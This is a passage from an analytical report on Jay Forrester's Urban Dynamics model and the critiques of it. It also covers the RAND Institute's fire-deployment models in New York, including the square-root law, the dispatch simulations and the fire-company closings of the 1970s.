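next stock = present stock + (inflow − outflow) × length of step.

Feedback arises because the flows depend on the stocks. For example, as more workers arrive, housing fills up, which discourages others from coming. Forrester's model has nine stocks:

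| | Newest or best paid | Middle | Oldest or worst paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | New enterprise | Mature business | Declining industry |
| Housing | Premium | Worker | Underemployed |
| Population | Managers and professionals | Labour | Underemployed |

The "underemployed" include the unemployed, people in unskilled or marginal jobs, and people who might look for work only during an economic boom. The model represents a "typical" city, which The Harvard Crimson (1971) described as having exactly the features that American cities share.

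Buildings move from left to right across the table as they age. Premium housing becomes worker housing after about 30 years, worker housing becomes underemployed housing after about 50, and underemployed housing lasts roughly another 50. In a city with 90,000 premium homes, about 3,000 would become worker housing in a normal year. Businesses also age, and older ones employ fewer people. The underemployed can rise into the labour class and fall back again, while workers can become managers but never move back down.

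The city's land area is fixed. Louis Alfeld, who directed MIT's urban dynamics work from 1970 to 1975, explains in *Urban dynamics–The first fifty years* (1995) how the share of land already built on affects construction. Builders are cautious when a city is nearly empty, because it has few supporting businesses or roads. Construction speeds up as the city grows, then slows as the good sites run out and land prices rise. Forrester entered this relationship as a curve and used similar curves throughout the model.

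Each class has its own migration. For the underemployed, the equation has the form

arrivals per year = *n* × (labour + underemployed) × *M*,

where *n* is a normal rate and *M* is the city's attractiveness compared with everywhere else. *M* is the product of five multipliers. They represent the chance of rising into the labour class, available housing, public spending per head, jobs, and the presence of a low-cost housing programme. Values above 1 attract people and values below 1 deter them, so plentiful housing can make up for scarce jobs. People respond to *M* only after a delay, since news of a city's conditions takes time to spread. Everywhere else is a "limitless environment", which can send or receive any number of people without changing.

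### Why new housing fills up

Forrester's best-known argument can be made with only two of the multipliers. A hypothetical city has 100,000 low-income households, each with one person who wants work. It has 125,000 low-cost homes and 80,000 jobs. Its attractiveness is homes per household times jobs per household, and everywhere else scores 1. The city also scores 1 (1.25 × 0.8), so as many households leave as arrive. The federal government then pays for 55,000 more homes.

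| | Homes | Jobs | Households | Households without work | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 125,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1.25 × 0.80 = 1 |
| Just after it | 180,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1.80 × 0.80 = 1.44 |
| After migration | 180,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 | 1.50 × 0.67 = 1 |

Households keep moving in until the city is no more attractive than anywhere else. Housing is still more plentiful than before, but twice as many households have no work. Forrester added that the new homes occupy land employers could have used. If the city also loses 8,000 jobs because of the housing programme, migration stops at about 114,000 households, about 42,000 of which have no work.

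Forrester's full model starts with a nearly empty city and runs for 250 years. In The Harvard Crimson's summary, business, housing and population grow exponentially for the first hundred years, until the land runs out. Few new businesses then open, existing ones age and shed jobs, and housing passes down to poorer tenants. Underemployed people keep arriving because housing is plentiful, even though jobs are scarce. Eventually some housing decays so much that replacing it with businesses is profitable, and the city partly revives before declining again. These swings shrink until the city settles into stagnation, with few new businesses and many underemployed people.

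### Policies for a stagnant city

Forrester introduced each policy into this stagnant city and ran the model for another fifty years. He made generous assumptions about the four conventional programmes, but they still did badly.

| Programme | Forrester's assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Public works, or transport to jobs outside the city | More people move up, but migrants recreate the problem on a larger scale and taxes rise |
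| Training | Free to the city, always successful, reaches 5% of the underemployed each year | Small gains in mobility and new enterprise, mostly offset by migration; labour becomes more crowded |
| Outside financial aid | Pays for better schools, health care or welfare | 8% more underemployed people, and 9% more per available job; local taxes rise |
| Low-cost housing | Costs the city nothing and aims to house 5% of the underemployed each year | Manages only 2.5% a year for lack of land and labour; business and the tax base shrink |

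Demolishing slum housing had better results. Shellard (1971), in *No Mean City*, a review for actuaries, lists more new and mature businesses, more housing for the fully employed, fewer underemployed people per job, and lower taxes. The gains were larger when Forrester also encouraged new enterprise. Neither forcing new enterprise on its own nor forcing declining businesses to close had much net effect. Forrester concluded that a city should clear slum housing and put new businesses on the land. He argued that this would also benefit the poor, because those who remained would have a better chance of moving up into skilled work.

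### Curves that nobody had measured

Forrester had to put numbers on every relationship in the model, such as how many more people come when housing becomes 10 per cent more plentiful. Shellard thought Forrester had relied mainly on judgement, then adjusted the curves until the city grew, matured and decayed as real cities seemed to. That resemblance was the main evidence for the model, but it is weak evidence, because many different sets of curves could produce the same rise and decline and still give different results for demolition. Shellard suggested testing the policies with other plausible curves. He also observed that officials without a model were guessing too, and that real programmes had turned out closer to Forrester's results than to their sponsors' hopes.

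Jarzynka (2006), in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, ran some tests of this kind. Jarzynka was a master's student in public policy who openly supported subsidised housing, but several of the changes made very little difference. In Forrester's equations, a housing programme can by itself make the city up to three times as attractive to the underemployed, on top of the effect of the extra homes. Jarzynka thought this multiplier far too high, partly because other cities would also get federal money and partly because subsidised housing usually has long waiting lists. Yet removing it left the curves with much the same shape.

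The model's assumption that housing loses value as it ages was also doubtful, since some old neighbourhoods are very expensive. Jarzynka's longer essay reports almost no correlation between the median age and median value of owner-occupied homes in 284 American metropolitan areas in 1990, and only a weak one in 2000. But a comparison of whole metropolitan areas is weak evidence of whether a particular house loses value. When Jarzynka changed the model so that some old housing became premium housing again, the simulated city developed in nearly the same way.

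Forrester had predicted this sort of result. He held that the behaviour of a complex system depends mostly on its structure and is insensitive to many of its parameters. But the model was very sensitive to one curve, which makes the city less attractive to workers when it has more underemployed people. Forrester set the effect to zero when there were two workers for every underemployed person. With equal numbers of each, the city was 80 per cent as attractive to workers. Jarzynka lowered that to 50 per cent and applied the same curve to managers. All three classes shrank by at least 10 per cent and much of the land emptied.

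Jarzynka thought this supported the model, since it could now reproduce Detroit. But it is also a reason to be wary of Forrester's advice. Forrester wanted to clear housing because his simulated city had no room for employers. Redrawing a curve that nobody had measured produced a city that lacked employers even though it had plenty of room for them.

### Race, suburbs and empty buildings

Detroit does not fit the theory well. Jarzynka, drawing on the historian Thomas Sugrue, describes a city that had cleared slums, zoned large areas for industry and built little public housing, and that had a skilled workforce. Employers left anyway, many for places with cheaper labour, and by the 1990s Detroit had about 60,000 empty lots. Lenders, trade guilds and segregated schools had kept many Black residents from buying homes or entering better jobs. Forrester's model does not include race, so every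 underemployed person in it has the same chance of moving up.

Soon after the book came out, Forrester presented it to a group of city executives, and a New York official from Harlem raised this objection. He told Forrester that anyone who ignored the conflict between Black and white was ignoring the urban problem, and that Harlem certainly did not have too much housing. By Forrester's account, the man changed his mind after about five hours of discussion, decided that New York's problem was economic, and produced a report on empty and abandoned housing in every borough.

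The official's first remark and his later report are compatible. Forrester's book describes stagnant cities with both overcrowded homes and empty buildings, since poor families share rooms while landlords abandon property. But the model has a single stock for all low-cost housing, whether habitable or derelict, so a stagnant city in the model appears to have more low-cost homes than low-income households. If that were true, building more would be pointless and demolishing some would do little harm.

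Jarzynka moved unlivable buildings into a separate stock, and the model's housing surplus became a shortage. In the revised model, demolishing 5 per cent of the unlivable buildings each year barely helped the city. The earlier version was clearly misspecified. Its equations treated condemned flats as homes, so even a perfect count of New York's buildings would not have corrected the error.

The model also leaves out the suburbs, which is a similar fault. Employers and well-paid workers were moving there, and in the model a manager who moved five miles out and drove back to the same office would have left the city altogether. Members of Forrester's group knew about the problem. A System Dynamics Society list of their memos includes one from 1971 on modelling the city and its suburbs.

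The model's assumption of an unchanging outside world is a bigger problem for national policy. In the numerical example, suppose every city builds 55,000 homes at once. Every city then scores 1.44, so nobody has a reason to move, and all the original households get better housing with no new competition for jobs. The homes would still take up land, but the influx of migrants that did most of the damage would not happen. Forrester's argument is therefore much stronger as advice to a single city than to a country. Yet Forrester (1971) grew out of his testimony to a House of Representatives committee the previous October, in which he warned against low-cost housing programmes.

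### Rider's test of demolition

Demolition was the most drastic of Forrester's proposals, and a RAND study soon tested it with real data. Rider (1972), in *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City*, started from Forrester's model and built an economic model of the city's housing market. It used New York's figures on housing stock, rents, operating expenses and the return on capital, which landlords consider when deciding whether to build, repair or abandon. Rider then ran the policies over a range of parameter values instead of one set of guesses.

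He agreed with Forrester that demolishing more slum housing while restricting new construction would drive the poor out of New York, because they would no longer find adequate housing. But the policies produced little of the benefit Forrester had promised. They had little effect on the availability of jobs, upward mobility or the number of workers coming to the city.

The same thing can happen in the small example. Suppose the city demolishes 45,000 of its original 125,000 homes instead of building more. That leaves 80,000 homes and 80,000 jobs, and migration stops when 80,000 households remain. Unemployment falls from 20 per cent to zero without any new jobs. A mayor who judged the policy by the ratio of workers to jobs would consider it a success, even though 20,000 low-income households had to move elsewhere.

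Forrester expected more than this, because he thought businesses would build on the cleared land and hire people. Without that hiring, the policy would remove poor residents rather than help them, and Rider did not find much of an effect. Rider mainly modeled housing, so his results are stronger evidence about displacement than about what employers would do with vacant land. Detroit provides some evidence about employers, and it also goes against Forrester. The demolition proposal looks like the weakest part of *Urban Dynamics*, because Rider confirmed its main harm but not its main benefits.

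Forrester judged policies by the economic health of the city, using measures that included jobs, business activity, taxes and mobility. Jarzynka suggested other criteria, such as minimum living standards or who gains and who loses. The ratio of underemployed people to jobs is an especially poor proxy for the welfare of the underemployed, because it can improve when they leave the city.

### Forrester's defence

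Forrester had answers to many of these criticisms. He replied to complaints about missing data by saying that social scientists had measured the parts of cities separately, when what mattered was how the parts were connected. William Patterson, an engineer and management consultant, thought the approach promising but wanted researchers to find those connections by observation. Patterson notes in *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, published in Reason, that Forrester presented the book as a start on the subject but still drew policy conclusions from it.

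Patterson also suspected that the model city resists intervention because of how Forrester built it. He compared it to a building where a visitor feels too hot and opens a window beside the thermostat. The cold draught turns the heating on, and most of the building gets hotter. The visitor might conclude that buildings can't be cooled, when lowering the thermostat's setting would work. According to Patterson, Forrester had put every variable inside the feedback loops and left out anything like the setting. That is an overstatement, since the land area and the policy programmes are outside the loops. But Forrester did hold the national economy, technology and conditions in other cities constant, and these are among the things most likely to change a city's fortunes.

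Defenders of system dynamics say such a model is for understanding patterns of behaviour, and that critics are wrong to judge it as a forecast. The distinction is reasonable. A forecast would give Boston's unemployment rate in 1985, whereas a pattern might be that migrants use up some of the benefit of a local programme. Feedback of this kind does exist. *Urban Modeling Traditions*, a 2025 review by O'Neill, Rahmanadad and colleagues, gives the example of a widened highway, which encourages more driving until traffic fills the new lanes.

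However, a pattern is not enough to choose a policy. Suppose only 5,000 of the 20,000 extra households move to the example city, because the rest never hear about the homes or cannot afford to move. Migration still adds to unemployment, as Forrester said it would, but the city ends with 1.71 homes per household, up from 1.25, and many residents would think the programme worthwhile. Jarzynka cites research finding that the cheapest vacant homes tend to go to people who already live in the city. Planners therefore need to measure migration to know whether Forrester's warning matters in practice, although he thought he could mostly do without such measurements.

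White, Dajani and Wright (1974), in *System Dynamics Approach to Urban Planning*, similarly concluded that *Urban Dynamics* did not accurately represent a city but that simulating social systems had great potential. In a later interview, MIT's *Jay Forrester SM ’45 part 2*, Forrester still called low-cost housing a "double-edged sword for producing poverty".

### Lowell and the housing department

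The federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave Forrester's group about $210,000 to find out whether the model was valid and useful. HUD insisted on an advisory committee that included some of his harshest critics. Its members wanted published data or research behind each relationship, and Forrester's group asked them to propose alternatives to test. HUD answered that if the committee failed to correct a doubtful hypothesis, "this isn't evidence that the hypothesis should stand". HUD was right that the burden of proof lay with Forrester's group. But the committee had little time to learn the method, and its members could not easily run the model on the mainframe computers of the day.

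In June 1973 Forrester wrote to HUD that many of its objections applied to other kinds of modelling, not his. Some HUD officials were worried instead about a theory that favoured demolishing low-income housing where most residents were people of colour. HUD eventually rejected the work.

Meanwhile, the group was applying the model in Lowell, Massachusetts, an old textile city with 12 per cent unemployment. Old mills covered most of its industrial land, so Forrester's emphasis on land made sense to local leaders. Alfeld describes a factory on a newly cleared site that stood empty after its owner lost a defence contract. The owner lent it to the school board for a year. The board then turned down a chance to buy it cheaply because it thought Lowell needed the building for jobs. Six months later the computer company Wang bought it and brought 1,000 jobs.

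This is the best story in favour of the model, but Alfeld admits that nobody could separate its influence from everything else affecting Lowell. Wang might have chosen another site in the city anyway, or the board might have refused even without the model. The group had adjusted some parameters to reproduce Lowell's historical growth, but the city had no good historical data on housing and jobs to check the result against. Alfeld was still sure the model had helped.

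Lowell also did not carry out Forrester's most controversial advice, which was to demolish slum housing. Residents had protested against a plan to clear slum housing for a highway and commercial buildings, and the council had rejected it a few months before HUD signed the contract. The measures Alfeld describes were incentives for firms to refurbish and expand, and strict enforcement of the building code to slow the decay of housing. Those are sensible policies for an old industrial city, but their success would not have shown that Forrester was right about demolition.

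### The same theory for other clients

Alfeld used the ideas elsewhere in the 1970s and 1980s, and the results depended heavily on who proposed them. In Boston, he and his colleagues warned that the city's plan would create well-paid office jobs for commuters while poorer residents went without work. Planners defended the plan, and Alfeld later thought the group had asked for too much at once. He had more success as a planning director in Marlborough, Massachusetts, where he based a programme of repairs, parking and land purchases on the theory. He never mentioned urban dynamics or computer simulation to the people who approved the programme.

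Residents of Concord, the prosperous town where Forrester lived, wanted to stop growth. They learned from Alfeld's simple models that people will keep moving to an attractive town until some drawback stops them, and that the town can choose the drawback. Concord in effect chose expensive housing, by buying up land that developers could have used and limiting its utility network. Between 1970 and 1990 the population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500, while the price of a typical three-bedroom house went from $42,500 to over $300,000. Alfeld counts Concord as a success and remarks that only newcomers paid for it, but newcomers had no say in the choice.

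The developer of Palm Coast, a new town in Florida, used a descendant of the model in hearings with state officials. The company wanted to show that older houses would eventually become affordable, so it did not need to build as much affordable housing at the start. Work on the model intensified before hearings and slowed once the company had its permits. Alfeld says the planners also learned from the model and used it to restrain their sales staff. But the company paid for the model and chose when to present it, which made this use the most open to political capture.

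### From city policy to SimCity

These local cases are the best-documented influence that *Urban Dynamics* had on policy. There is less evidence for larger claims. Glitch, summarising an essay by Kevin Baker, links Forrester's work to "benign neglect", the Nixon administration's policy of cutting services to poor city dwellers in the late 1960s. But the book came out only in 1969, and the administration's own housing department later rejected the model. Officials who already wanted to spend less may well have liked Forrester's conclusions, but that does not show that he changed their minds.

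Forrester's influence on ideas was much wider. He went on to simulate the whole world for the Club of Rome, a group concerned with humanity's long-term future, and Project Cybersyn's team in Chile used his group's software to write an economic simulator. Urban planners became more sceptical, especially after one of them, Douglass Lee, attacked large urban models in general in 1973. O'Neill and colleagues credit *Urban Dynamics* as one of the first attempts to treat a city as a single changing system. They also want today's modellers to prioritise calibrating their models against data.

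Far more people met Forrester's approach through the video game *SimCity*. Its designer, Will Wright, read *Urban Dynamics* while trying to bring a map editor to life. In *The Replay Interviews*, he recalls that Forrester's city had no map and was "just numbers", like a spreadsheet. Wright combined that approach with cellular automata, grids in which each square changes according to the state of its neighbours, so that effects such as crowding could spread across a map. The game came out in 1989. Paul Starr wrote in *The American Prospect* (1994) that it had sold two million copies and had probably introduced more people to urban planning than any book.

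Unlike Forrester, Wright let players decide what a successful city was, as he explains in a remark quoted by The Strong National Museum of Play. He also differed from Forrester in thinking it hopeless to use such simulations for prediction. In The Obscuritory's *When SimCity got serious* (2020), he calls the game "a caricature of the way a city works".

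## How the RAND models placed New York's fire companies

Analysts from the RAND Corporation began working with New York's Fire Department in January 1968. Unlike Forrester, who had chosen to do without such data, they had five years of computer records covering every alarm, although nobody had analysed them and the punch cards took months to clean up. Their question was also much narrower than his. They wanted to know how many fire companies the city needed, where to put them and how many to send to each alarm. A fire company is one vehicle with its crew, usually an engine, which pumps water, or a ladder truck. New York had about 375.

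Alarms had nearly doubled in five years, from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, according to *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar 2004), a history co-written by a member of the team. Some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour. The Department's operating costs had also risen, from $99 million in 1957–58 to $311 million in 1970–71 (Swersey 1971, *Applications of Systems Analysis to Urban Fire Protection*). Adding companies was expensive because wages made up over 95 per cent of the budget in every year from 1968 to 1974 (Rider and Jacobs 1975, *An Analysis of New York City Fire Department Expenditures*).

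Mayor John Lindsay's budget director brought in RAND, which wanted work outside the military. In 1969 the city and RAND jointly set up the New York City-RAND Institute. Some city officials thought its researchers were spies for the mayor, but the fire chief saw them as allies in making changes he already wanted. His support helped get the team's results used, but it also makes the models' influence hard to separate from his own plans.

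The first assignment was the Department's overloaded communications system, which many people wanted to replace with a computer. Swersey found that in Brooklyn the delay before dispatch grew slowly as alarms rose to about 25 an hour, then passed three minutes at 30 alarms an hour and reached about eleven minutes at 35. The bottleneck was a single person making the dispatch decisions one at a time. In a test, splitting the borough between two decision-makers let the office handle 43 alarms in an hour, more than it ever had before.

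### The square-root law

After days in a room papered with maps of firehouses and fires, Peter Kolesar wondered why there was no general law for how many companies an area needed. Edward Blum, the project's leader, immediately told him there was one, because "distance is the square root of area". They spent months developing and testing the idea, which Kolesar and Blum (1973) set out in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*.

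If a city spaces *N* companies evenly over *A* square miles, each company covers *A*/*N* square miles. If that area is a square, its sides are √(*A*/*N*) miles long. With the firehouse in the middle and streets parallel to the sides, a fire is on average a quarter of a side away along each of the two street directions, so the engine drives an average of half a side, or 0.5√(*A*/*N*) miles. Placing the firehouses at random would leave gaps and overlaps, raising the multiplier from 0.5 to about 0.63. *The Deployment of Emergency Services* (Walker, 1975) reports that a multiplier of about 0.55 worked well for fire companies in several cities.

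Companies already out at a fire can't answer another alarm. If *b* of them are busy on average, the law becomes

*D* = *c*√(*A*/(*N* − *b*)),

where *D* is the average distance to the nearest free company and *c* depends on the streets and the placing of the firehouses. To find *b*, the analyst multiplies the number of alarms an hour by the total hours that companies spend on each. Four alarms an hour that each take two company-hours will keep eight companies busy.

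Take an area of 16 square miles with 16 companies, and let *c* be 0.6. Closing one company has these effects:

| | Distance with 16 companies | Distance with 15 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company busy | 0.60 miles | 0.62 miles | 3% |
| Eight busy | 0.85 miles | 0.91 miles | 7% |

Closing a company does more harm in the busy area because the remaining companies still have the same amount of work to do at fires. The area loses one of its eight free companies, rather than one of sixteen.

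### From miles to seconds

*Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* describes a model of travel time and a field test in New York. In the model, an engine on a short trip speeds up for half the distance and brakes for the other half. If it speeds up and brakes at the same rate *a*, a trip of distance *D* takes 2√(*D*/*a*). On a longer trip, the engine reaches a cruising speed *v* and takes *D*/*v* + *v*/*a*. In the summer of 1971, 15 companies timed more than 2,000 responses, although the union resisted at first. The time of day and regional traffic seemed to make little difference to average speeds.

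With the typical values Walker gives from several cities, a trip of more than 0.38 miles takes about 0.65 + 1.7*D* minutes, where *D* is the distance in miles. At the average distances in the example, closing a company adds about two seconds of travel time when no companies are busy and about six seconds when eight are busy.

Some people would lose much more time than those averages. The firehouses in the example are about a mile apart, so someone living next door to the closed one would wait over two minutes longer for the first engine, even if every other company was free. Walker describes the square-root formula as a tool for rough estimates across an area, since it doesn't account for individual firehouses and fires or for barriers such as rivers.

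### Simulating the Bronx

The team had already built a more detailed model in 1968 and 1969, a computer simulation of fire operations in the Bronx. It generated alarms at random and followed each one through dispatch, the drive and the work at the scene until the companies were free again. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) describes it as a way to compare policies for locating, moving and dispatching companies.

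Dispatchers traditionally answered an alarm from a street box by sending the three nearest engines and two nearest ladders, or as many of those as were free. In busy areas, they often sent fewer than five companies. *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models* (Ignall, Kolesar and Walker, 1978) reports a simulated run of the South Bronx in which ladders were free 62 per cent of the time, but only 34 per cent of the alarms under this rule got two ladders.

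The simulation soon became useful in a labour dispute. The unions wanted more companies to relieve their members, while managers proposed sending only two engines and one ladder to each box alarm. Swersey reports that when the team simulated both proposals, adding companies cut the workload less than expected, because the traditional rule sent the extra companies to alarms that had previously received fewer than five. Sending fewer companies to each alarm brought the first two engines and first ladder sooner, but delayed the third engine and second ladder.

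The team then combined the smaller dispatch with a few extra companies during the busy night hours. Workload fell substantially, and every vehicle arrived sooner on average, including the third engine and second ladder. Companies that would have gone to a minor fire or a false alarm were free for the next call, so a third engine called later from nearby could arrive before one sent immediately from far away. The city adopted this plan, but the firefighters' union defeated the team's broader proposals to match the number of companies on duty to the hourly alarm rate.

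Adaptive response applied the same reasoning to individual alarms. Dispatchers sent fewer companies to alarms that were probably minor and more to those that might be serious. The mathematics was elaborate, but Green and Kolesar say the Department applied the policy using simple ranked lists of high-priority alarm boxes. If an alarm that looks minor turns out to be a serious fire, some of the companies it needs set off late. That risk is worth taking only if the companies held back are likely to be needed elsewhere.

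Nearby Yonkers had adopted a policy similar to New York's to deal with false alarms, but it had fewer than five false alarms a day, and two alarms overlapped less than 2 per cent of the time. Walker (1974) calculated in *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems* that sending more companies would give about 100 building fires a year a better response and add less than one run a day to the busiest company's work.

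Ignall and colleagues also used the simulation to test the square-root law, making seven runs with 12 to 31 ladder companies and 5 to 30 alarms an hour. They did not experiment on real streets because taking companies away from an area could have led to deaths. The law fitted well when they used the number of companies free at the moment of each alarm.

The law is less accurate when planners use the average number of free companies, as they must. In the earlier example, suppose four companies are free half the time and twelve the other half. The average is still eight, but the average distance is 0.95 miles instead of 0.85. In the South Bronx simulation, distance rose somewhat faster than the law predicts as free companies became scarce. The fitted curve implies that losing one of eight free companies would increase the distance by about 9 per cent, not 7. The researchers considered that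 close enough, and it probably was for rough comparisons, but the error makes closures in the busiest areas look less harmful than they are.

The law's good fit to a simulation is also limited evidence that it holds in a real city. Ignall and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the simulation is valid. Kolesar and Blum also used some real measurements, so the law had other support.

### Equal service or the lowest average

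Dividing fire companies between neighbourhoods involves the same choice as dividing buses between routes. Walker's 1974 paper describes a city with ten companies and two regions of equal size, one of which has many more fires. In this report's numerical version, each region covers 10 square miles, *c* stays at 0.6, every company is assumed to be available, and one region has eight times as many alarms as the other.

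| Companies in busy and quiet regions | Distance in busy region | Distance in quiet region | Average over all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.85 miles | 0.85 miles | 0.85 miles |
| 7 and 3 | 0.72 miles | 1.10 miles | 0.76 miles |
| 8 and 2 | 0.67 miles | 1.34 miles | 0.75 miles |

Splitting the companies evenly between the two regions gives equal service, while putting eight in the busy region and two in the quiet one gives the lowest average. A split of seven and three achieves most of the improvement in the average and serves the quiet region much better than eight and two.

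The Parametric Allocation Model, which the team developed in 1972 and 1973, let officials choose among such compromises by setting one number. A value of 0 equalised average travel times between regions, a value of 1 minimised the average travel time to all incidents, and large values evened out the companies' workloads. Walker reports that a value between 0 and 1 produced allocations close to those several cities already used. A run cost about twenty cents, but RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974) warned that the model could not evaluate specific locations.

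Unlike the bus formula, this model let a fire chief or mayor see how each setting would affect each region before choosing one. Walker thought residents of the quiet region should not be "penalized for being careful and not having a lot of fires". But a region may also have few fires because its buildings are newer or its residents richer, and then the argument for protecting it equally is weaker.

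### Response time as a proxy

Swersey states that the Department's main aim was to minimise loss of life and property. The team instead judged policies mostly by response time, the time between an alarm and a company's arrival. One reason was that moving a firehouse affects travel time but not how soon somebody notices a fire. Deaths were also too rare to show quickly whether moving a few companies had helped. Carter and Ignall discuss the use of such proxies and the difficulty of handling rare events like loss of life.

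The researchers acknowledged the gap in a 1975 article, quoted by Thomson (2012) in *Fire Engineering*, which presumed that faster responses would mean fewer deaths and less damage "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". That presumption is a reasonable basis for choosing between two plans if one is faster everywhere and costs no more, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to close a company. The city then has to weigh a known saving against extra seconds whose effect on deaths and damage nobody has measured.

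RAND later tested part of the assumption in *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), which used records of 115,000 building fires in New York between 1968 and 1970. The study counted a fire as serious if it had destroyed more than 15 per cent of the building's contents. In nine of ten cases examined, the share of fires that were already serious when the first company arrived rose with the distance the company had travelled. In wooden and other non-fireproof buildings, the share typically rose by about 5 per cent for each extra mile.

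These results support the direction of the proxy. If the 5 per cent is a proportional increase, an extra mile would raise the share of fires that were serious on arrival from, say, 5 in 100 to only 5.25, so small changes in distance would make little difference. But the study measured damage to contents, not deaths, and it covered years before the closures.

Thomson objects mainly to comparing areas by response time at all. Cities tend to put companies where there are many fires, which makes response times short there. When money runs out, the short times make those areas look overprotected. The 1975 article partly guarded against this by comparing areas with the same hazard rating. How well that worked depends on whether the ratings captured the real differences in danger.

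### What the models held fixed

The models also left out several ways in which a closure could affect the fires themselves.

| Held fixed | What could change in a real city |
|---|---|
| Number and location of alarms | Slower responses or burnt-out buildings could lead to more fires |
| Time companies spend at a fire | A fire that burns longer before they arrive could take longer to put out |
| Work at the scene | Tired or smaller crews could fight fires less effectively |
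| Speed over a given distance | Local traffic or bad weather could delay particular trips |

Most importantly, neither the simulation nor the square-root formula had any way for a change in fire protection to affect the number of fires. Analysts fed alarms into the simulation from historical records or a random generator, and entered an alarm rate into the formula. The Institute studied the causes of the rise in alarms separately, so its researchers knew that fire rates could change, and they could rerun the models with higher forecasts. But someone had to supply those forecasts, because closing a fire company in the models did not increase the number of alarms.

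Even a small increase in firefighting work caused by delay could matter. In the busy example, the formula predicts that closing one of 16 companies increases the distance by 7 per cent. If slower arrivals also made each fire take 10 per cent more work, the average number of busy companies would rise from 8 to 8.8, and the distance would be 0.96 miles, 14 per cent more than before the closure. The 10 per cent figure is invented, but the models assumed that delay added no work at all. The RAND team measured distances and speeds carefully but left this feedback out, whereas Forrester had made feedback central to his model of a city and guessed at its strength.

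### The changes of November 1972

In November 1972 the Department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently relocated seven others. Alarm rates had fallen slightly by then, and pressure on the budget was growing. Walker says the square-root model was the main one behind these decisions. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times*, which combines the square-root law with the alarm rate and the time companies spend on each alarm, says only that the changes were partly based on its analysis. The analysts looked for areas with favourable response times, where closing a company would still leave service at least as good as in other areas with the same hazard rating.

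The Department also introduced adaptive response in areas with many fires. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the team's 1975 article, credits the changes with saving over $5 million a year, reducing companies' workloads and distributing companies more equitably. Green and Kolesar put the Department's operating budget at $375 million, so the saving was only a little over 1 per cent of that, but about ten times the project's annual cost to the city.

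The team itself made these claims, in work that won second prize in a competition for applied management science. The saving is easier to accept than the claim about equity, which assumes that response times and hazard ratings are the right way to compare neighbourhoods. The article's summary of benefits includes no reduction in deaths or fire damage.

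## The New York fire-company closings and the dispute over blame

The changes of November 1972 were the first of several rounds of cuts. The fullest dated account is Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal of Flood's book, which blames the Fire Department's leadership for much of the destruction of the South Bronx. Wolfe belongs to the family of John O'Hagan, who was fire chief and then commissioner in those years, so her judgements of him call for some caution, but her dates and company numbers are easier to check.

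| Date | Change | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 to October 1972 | Hiring freeze; the uniformed force falls by 429, about 3% | Budget |
| November 1972 | Department disbands six companies and moves seven | Square-root model, under budget pressure |
| Late 1974 | Mayor Abraham Beame announces twelve closings; O'Hagan bargains him down to eight | Budget for the number, models for the choice |
| 2 July 1975 | City lays off 1,600 firefighters and closes 21 companies; all 21 reopen within 17 days | Fiscal crisis |
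| November 1975 | Department closes seven companies | Budget for the number, models for the choice |
| December 1975 to December 1976 | Department rehires all but 83 of the firefighters still laid off | Partly federal grants |

These closings are hard to divide into those based on the models and those forced by the crisis. Green and Kolesar recall that by 1974 the mayor's office was explicitly asking for closings, and analysts used the models to find the ones likely to do the least harm. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their 1998 book, add that the 1972 and 1974 rounds relied on a model comparing whole regions, while the 1975 and 1976 cuts also used one comparing individual firehouses. From 1974, the budget largely determined how many companies would close, and the models influenced which ones. In 1972 the models may also have affected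 the number, because their results led officials to believe that closings would do little harm.

Thomson reports that the Department also cut crews in 1975, from five firefighters to four on engines and from six to five on ladders. The uniformed force fell from a peak of 14,325 in 1970 to about 11,500 in 1975. By Wolfe's figures, the Department lost 19 per cent of its staff during the fiscal crisis but only 7 per cent of its companies. It had kept companies open partly by reducing crews, and the models included the number of companies but not crew size.

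Totals vary with the counting method. Thomson gives 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975, while Green and Kolesar count 24 locations closed by 1978 and ten companies permanently disbanded. Wolfe counts 28 companies disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977, with a net gain of five in the Bronx. Her period includes the expansion of the late 1960s, so the Bronx figure doesn't show the net change during the years of the cuts.

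### Fires, buildings and people

Wolfe takes these numbers of fires in buildings from the Department's annual reports:

| Year | Whole city | Bronx |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 47,492 | 10,937 |
| 1975 | 54,957 | 13,738 |
| 1976 | 56,810 | 13,996 |
| 1977 | 50,941 | 12,120 |
| 1978 | 44,670 | 10,054 |

Between 1969 and 1976 such fires rose by 20 per cent across the city and by 28 per cent in the Bronx. The risk to each remaining building in the worst areas must have risen faster, because the number of buildings was falling. Civilian fire deaths, by contrast, peaked at 310 in 1970 and numbered 245 in 1975 and 289 in 1976.

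Between the 1970 and 1980 censuses, 134 of the Bronx's 340 tracts lost housing units, and 38 of those lost at least half. The borough lost nearly 303,000 residents, about a fifth of its population. Middle-class families had been leaving since the 1950s, so not all of these residents were fleeing fires.

Several more dramatic numbers are unreliable. *A revealing account of the first time computer modeling met City Hall*, Penguin Random House's description of the book Wolfe attacks, says more than 600,000 people were displaced but gives no source. *The Fires Next Time*, a review in New Politics, repeats the book's claim that one neighbourhood had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Wolfe found that 836 was the number of housing units in that census tract, and that the number of units had risen to 1,009 by 1980. An online discussion, *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s* (2017), says the whole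 borough lost 97 per cent of its buildings, which the tract figures rule out. The real losses were terrible, but they were concentrated in parts of the borough.

### The Wallaces' case

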